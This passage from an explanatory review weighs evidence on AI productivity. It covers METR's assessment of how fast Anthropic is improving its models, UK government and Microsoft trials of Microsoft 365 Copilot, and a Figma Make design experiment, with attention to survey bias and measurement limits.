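All of these results depend on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines for the same feature, M is 4 and the gain is 2x. If they use four times as many, the gain is only 1.4x. Demirer and colleagues found a similar increase in lines among the GitHub developers they followed, but only 20% more releases, which suggests that counting lines is a poor basis for the calculation.

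### Whether AI companies are developing models faster

Another approach is to look at the combined output of a company's staff, which for an AI developer means the rate at which its models improve. Two companies gave different accounts in autumn 2026.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News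 International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

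The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this measure 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. As Brinsa points out, an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster than it is.

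METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Even if METR's estimate is right, it is far from 12 times. The two figures can be consistent, because the poll covered individual work and the assessment covered the whole company's progress. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still wait a week for computing power, and then it may fail. Code review similarly limits the gain in ordinary software firms.

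Readers can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

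The outside assessment is still more credible than a company's statement about itself, because a company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its gains. A seller of coding assistants benefits from reports of large gains. Anthropic also has a safety policy with a threshold that is crossed if progress reaches twice its earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. In the public version of an August report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

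### Perceived and objective results across the literature

The systematic review by Wittig and colleagues shows how much the findings depend on the choice of evidence. It covers 45 papers, more than half of which used surveys. Because the papers used 187 different measures, the reviewers compared only the direction of the results. They took 167 results from the 27 papers that were explicitly about productivity and sorted them by whether developers had judged the outcome themselves and by how the paper reported it.

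| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| Tendency described in words | 54 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Statistical test | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% |

The remaining results were mixed, or gave the shares of respondents who chose each answer. The gap between 71% and 55% fits the view that developers overestimate their gains, but it may have other causes, since the perceived and objective results mostly come from different studies of different tools. Many survey questions also have no separate answer for a negative effect. As Wittig and colleagues point out, a developer who disagrees that an assistant has improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made her less productive.

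Some of the positive opinions probably describe gains that never happened, but the objective results are biased in the other direction. When a study tests for statistical significance, the reviewers count a result that fails the test as neutral, and many experiments have been too small to detect a moderate gain. The Google trial's estimated saving of 21% would count as neutral under this rule. So there were probably real gains behind some of the neutral results. The reviewers regard their comparison as exploratory, partly because several results can come from one paper.

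Developers were more critical of the tools than of their effects. Of eight results about the assistant's quality, five were negative, mostly complaints about wrong or invented code. So people who report a gain are not simply praising everything about the product, and their complaints can show a vendor or an employer what to fix. For example, the bank's engineers who named C# gave their employer more useful information than an average of hours saved.

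Surveys and interviews are also the only way to learn how developers feel about their work. Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people at BNY Mellon and identified six factors that matter for productivity with AI: self-sufficiency, frustration and mental load, the rate of finishing tasks, ease of review, technical expertise, and a sense of owning the work. Tests can measure expertise and logs can show how many tasks were finished, but only developers can report that they are worn out or no longer feel responsible for their code.

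Developers can also say which work they would have skipped without AI. In an internal Anthropic survey, which METR cites, staff estimated that this was 27% of the work they did with Claude. That figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, like every other estimate here, but it is probably easier for developers to judge whether they would have done a task at all than how many hours it would have taken. Researchers need to know this before they can work out how much value a gain in speed adds.

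METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same respondents. If they exaggerate about as much each time, their answers could reveal a change even if the gains they report are too high. In March 2027, METR could also compare the gain they report with the 2.5 times they forecast, though a match would show only that their beliefs were consistent.

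## Studies of assistants in office and design software

Companies can run tests on code and count pull requests, but they have no similar measures for most office work. No program can check whether a briefing gives a minister the right advice, and counting emails does not measure how useful they were. Researchers studying assistants in office and design software have therefore recorded how people spend their time, asked them how much time they saved, or set tasks with a known answer.

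Most of the evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text, summarises emails and answers questions about meetings inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It is a separate product from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant.

### Random licences and time spent on email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which was then selling each firm at most 300 Copilot licences. Firms that joined agreed to allocate at least 50 of these at random and recruited at least two workers for each one. Half of the workers received Copilot and the others worked without it, usually for 24 weeks.

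Microsoft's software recorded when people read emails, attended video meetings and edited documents, but the researchers could not see what anyone wrote or said. The average licence holder used Copilot in 41% of weeks, and 10% of licence holders never used it. Firms' averages ranged from 6% to 75%. A worker's firm predicted how often she used Copilot much better than her industry or earlier working habits did, perhaps because some firms offered more training or encouragement.

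Before the experiment, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (95% interval about 0.9 to 1.7). Licence holders replied to about as many email conversations as before and took no longer to reply, so they seem to have done much the same email work in less time.

Dillon and colleagues also estimate that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They used the same method that Cui and colleagues applied to coding trials to separate the effect of using a tool from the effect of being offered it. This method attributes the whole difference between the groups with and without the offer to regular users. Any time saved by someone who used Copilot in 40% of the weeks, and so counts as a non-user, is added to the regular users' estimated gain, so the 3.6-hour figure is probably too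 high.

A 2026 update of the paper gives a lower figure for users, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot saved about two hours a week, or 17%. The saving across everyone offered Copilot was 1.4 hours, close to the original estimate.

The definition of email time may also exaggerate the saving. The software counts email as one continuous session as long as the worker opens another message within 15 minutes. If she reads two one-minute emails with a ten-minute gap between them, the software records 12 minutes of email, but if she reads them one after the other, it records two. Copilot users did gather their email into fewer sessions, so some of the recorded saving may come from reading messages in batches. Batching could still help them, because each glance at the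 inbox interrupts other work, but it would free less time than recorded.

### Habits that depend on colleagues

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, but they spent no less time in Teams meetings. The offer of Copilot added an estimated five minutes a week to an average of 5.2 hours, with an interval from about one minute less to ten minutes more. This range rules out a useful saving for the average licence holder.

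The results for documents are less precise, because fewer than half of the participants used Word regularly. Licence holders did not clearly finish more documents or spend less time in Word. Documents with several editors, which took 12 days on average, were ready about 42 hours sooner in elapsed time, which includes nights and weekends. Documents with one editor took as long as before.

Dillon and colleagues think that people changed the habits they could change alone. A worker can choose to read a summary instead of a long email thread, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten the weekly team meeting. For the typical participant, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. Licence holders did arrive late to meetings or leave them early slightly more often, which needs no one's agreement. A similar dependence on other people may help explain why developers with agents write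 much more code but ship only a little more software.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, offers another possible explanation. Better meeting notes could just as easily lead people to hold more meetings, for example to brainstorm, as to hold fewer, and the two effects might cancel out. If so, the mix of meetings should have changed, but the researchers found little sign of this beyond a brief rise in large meetings, which were probably training sessions for Copilot.

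The experiment could not test the first explanation properly either. Copilot's effects did not differ clearly between workers with more licensed colleagues and those with fewer, but even in the half with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. A stronger test would assign licences to whole teams at random and measure whether their meetings changed.

### Minutes saved, according to civil servants

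The British government ran a larger trial of the same product, but relied mainly on users' own reports. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. The 7,115 users who completed a survey towards the end reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year. The trial had no comparison group.

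Respondents chose from ranges between less than five minutes and more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. They had no answers from nearly 13,000 licence holders. If those people had saved no time, the average for all licence holders would have been about 9 minutes. That assumption is pessimistic, because around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered.

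Usage records from one of the 12 organisations also cast doubt on the saving of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or just over one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but drafting a short email would not. Respondents to the cross-government survey may have used Copilot more often, since 39% said they used it several times a day.

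Another participant, the Department for Work and Pensions, added a comparison group. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares survey answers from 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences. Among licence holders, 63% said they saved at least half an hour a day. The department compared the two groups' answers about eight routine tasks and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

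The 19 minutes seems to be an average saving per task, so it measures something different from the 26 minutes. The department estimated the daily saving on each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and the average of those estimates is 19. Someone who did all eight tasks every day would save 155 minutes, but only 30% of licence holders claimed to save even one hour, so the task estimates may well be too high.

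The estimate also depends heavily on the analysts' adjustment for people's interest in AI, which raised it from between 10 and 12 minutes to 19. They had good reason to adjust for this, because licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. But staff reported their interest after months with Copilot, which may have changed that interest.

### Looking for productivity as well as satisfaction

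The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of the 1,000 Copilot licences in its pilot to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then asked them all to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Of these respondents, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied.

For each use of Copilot, staff recorded how long the task took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. The department then corrected the savings by counting the time spent as a loss if the person discarded Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5 hours. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

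The correction is too strict because it treats every new task as worthless. Suppose a civil servant makes a chart in one hour that would have taken her four by hand, and her team values it as much as two hours of her usual work. The uncorrected method records a saving of three hours and the corrected method records a loss of one hour, but the net gain is one hour's worth of her usual work. As with developers, a speed gain on a new task is a poor measure of the gain in value.

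The department checked the diaries by watching 11 people do short tasks. An analyst who did not know which of them had used Copilot marked the results out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min | 21 min | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a slide | 11 min | 19 min | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising two reports | 13 min | 42 min | 4 | 2.5 |
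| Writing an email | 8 min | 8 min | 4.3 | 4 |

Each group had only two or three people, so one slow or careless participant could account for any of these differences. The slide presented the results of the Excel analysis, so an error in the first task could also spoil the second. Even so, the slide task shows the danger of measuring time alone, since the time saving was about 40% but the slides were mostly wrong.

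The department concluded that bias had little effect on the time savings reported in the diaries. The observed tasks are too few to support that conclusion, and one is evidence against it. Diarists said Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the people observed using it for that task were slower.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The department also interviewed six colleagues without licences as a control group, and they had not noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so the lack of evidence does not show that Copilot failed to help. Some people said they used the time for policy work, others went to training sessions, and others took a lunchtime walk, which may have done them good but would not appear in a measure of the department's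 output.

Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences and that the government has since expanded to 31,000. Those decisions show that departments wanted the product, but they are weaker evidence that it paid for itself. The Department for Business and Trade was still assessing value for money when it published its evaluation.

### Designers and product managers

Design work is a little easier to test because researchers can show participants a picture of the result to produce. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* to test Figma Make, which turns written requests into working prototypes inside Figma, a program for designing apps and websites. All four researchers work for Figma, though an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

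The experiment included 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but usually leave the design to others. Half of each group, chosen at random, used Figma Make, and the other half edited by hand. Everyone received the same design for a social media app and three tasks: convert it to dark mode, add a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and create a comment panel that opens when the user clicks an icon. A moderator stopped the timer once the design matched the target picture.

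Among people who finished, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time. The table shows the estimated differences for each group.

| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 1 min 21 s slower (not significant) | 3 min 13 s faster (not significant) |
| Menu option | 1 min 10 s faster (not significant) | 4 min 34 s faster |
| Comment panel | 7 min 41 s faster | 15 min faster |
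| Share who finished the comment panel | +2 points (not significant) | +38 points |

Designers were clearly faster only on the comment panel, the longest task. Overall, they saved 17% of their time in one analysis, which was barely statistically significant, and 8% in another, which was not significant. A professional can change a colour scheme quickly by hand, so writing requests and waiting for results may take as long as doing the work. The tool also sometimes failed to produce an editable design, which added to the times.

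Product managers saved about a third of their time with Figma Make, but the higher completion rate may matter more. Judging from the figures, roughly three quarters of those with the tool completed the comment panel, compared with little more than a third of those without it. The people who finished without it were probably the most skilled, while those who finished with it included some who would otherwise have failed. Because the time comparison covers only finishers, it probably understates how much the tool helped product managers.

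Participants rated the quality of their own designs, and no independent judges assessed them. Of those with Figma Make, 20% thought their work was much better than what they could have made in Figma outside the study, compared with 2% of the others. The difference was significant for product managers but not for designers. A product manager may be pleased with a screen that a designer would find fault with. Stewart and colleagues recommend that future studies use expert judges. Matching the target picture doesn't show that a design is good either, because it can look right and still ignore a company's standard components, which would make it harder to change later.

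### Judging work that has no test

The target picture worked like a unit test because the researchers had decided on the answer beforehand. Most designs and documents have no such answer, so someone has to judge them. Judges are inconsistent, as METR found when maintainers reviewed code. Tests can catch some errors in code before review, but a wrong figure in a briefing stays there until a reader notices it. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 22% of respondents said they had seen Copilot present false information as fact and 43% said they had not. The second group may have received accurate answers or missed the errors.

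Choosing what to count is even harder. Some office jobs have a natural unit of output, and Stewart and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI raised the number of issues that workers resolved per hour by 15%. A policy adviser's work has no such unit. If her output were measured in emails or pages, it would appear to fall when Copilot helped her settle a question in one email instead of five, and to rise when it helped her write a 20-page report where two pages would do, even though the longer report would waste its recipients' time.

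More usage data would not solve this. Microsoft's annual report on work (2026) analysed trillions of usage signals and surveyed 20,000 people who use AI in their jobs, but such signals record activity, and a survey of users has no comparison group. A firm could learn more from a randomised trial in which the people who receive the work rate it without knowing whether AI was used, as reviewers could in a trial of coding agents. The trial would also need to record how long those people spent reading and correcting the work, since AI may save the writer time but take up more of the reader's.
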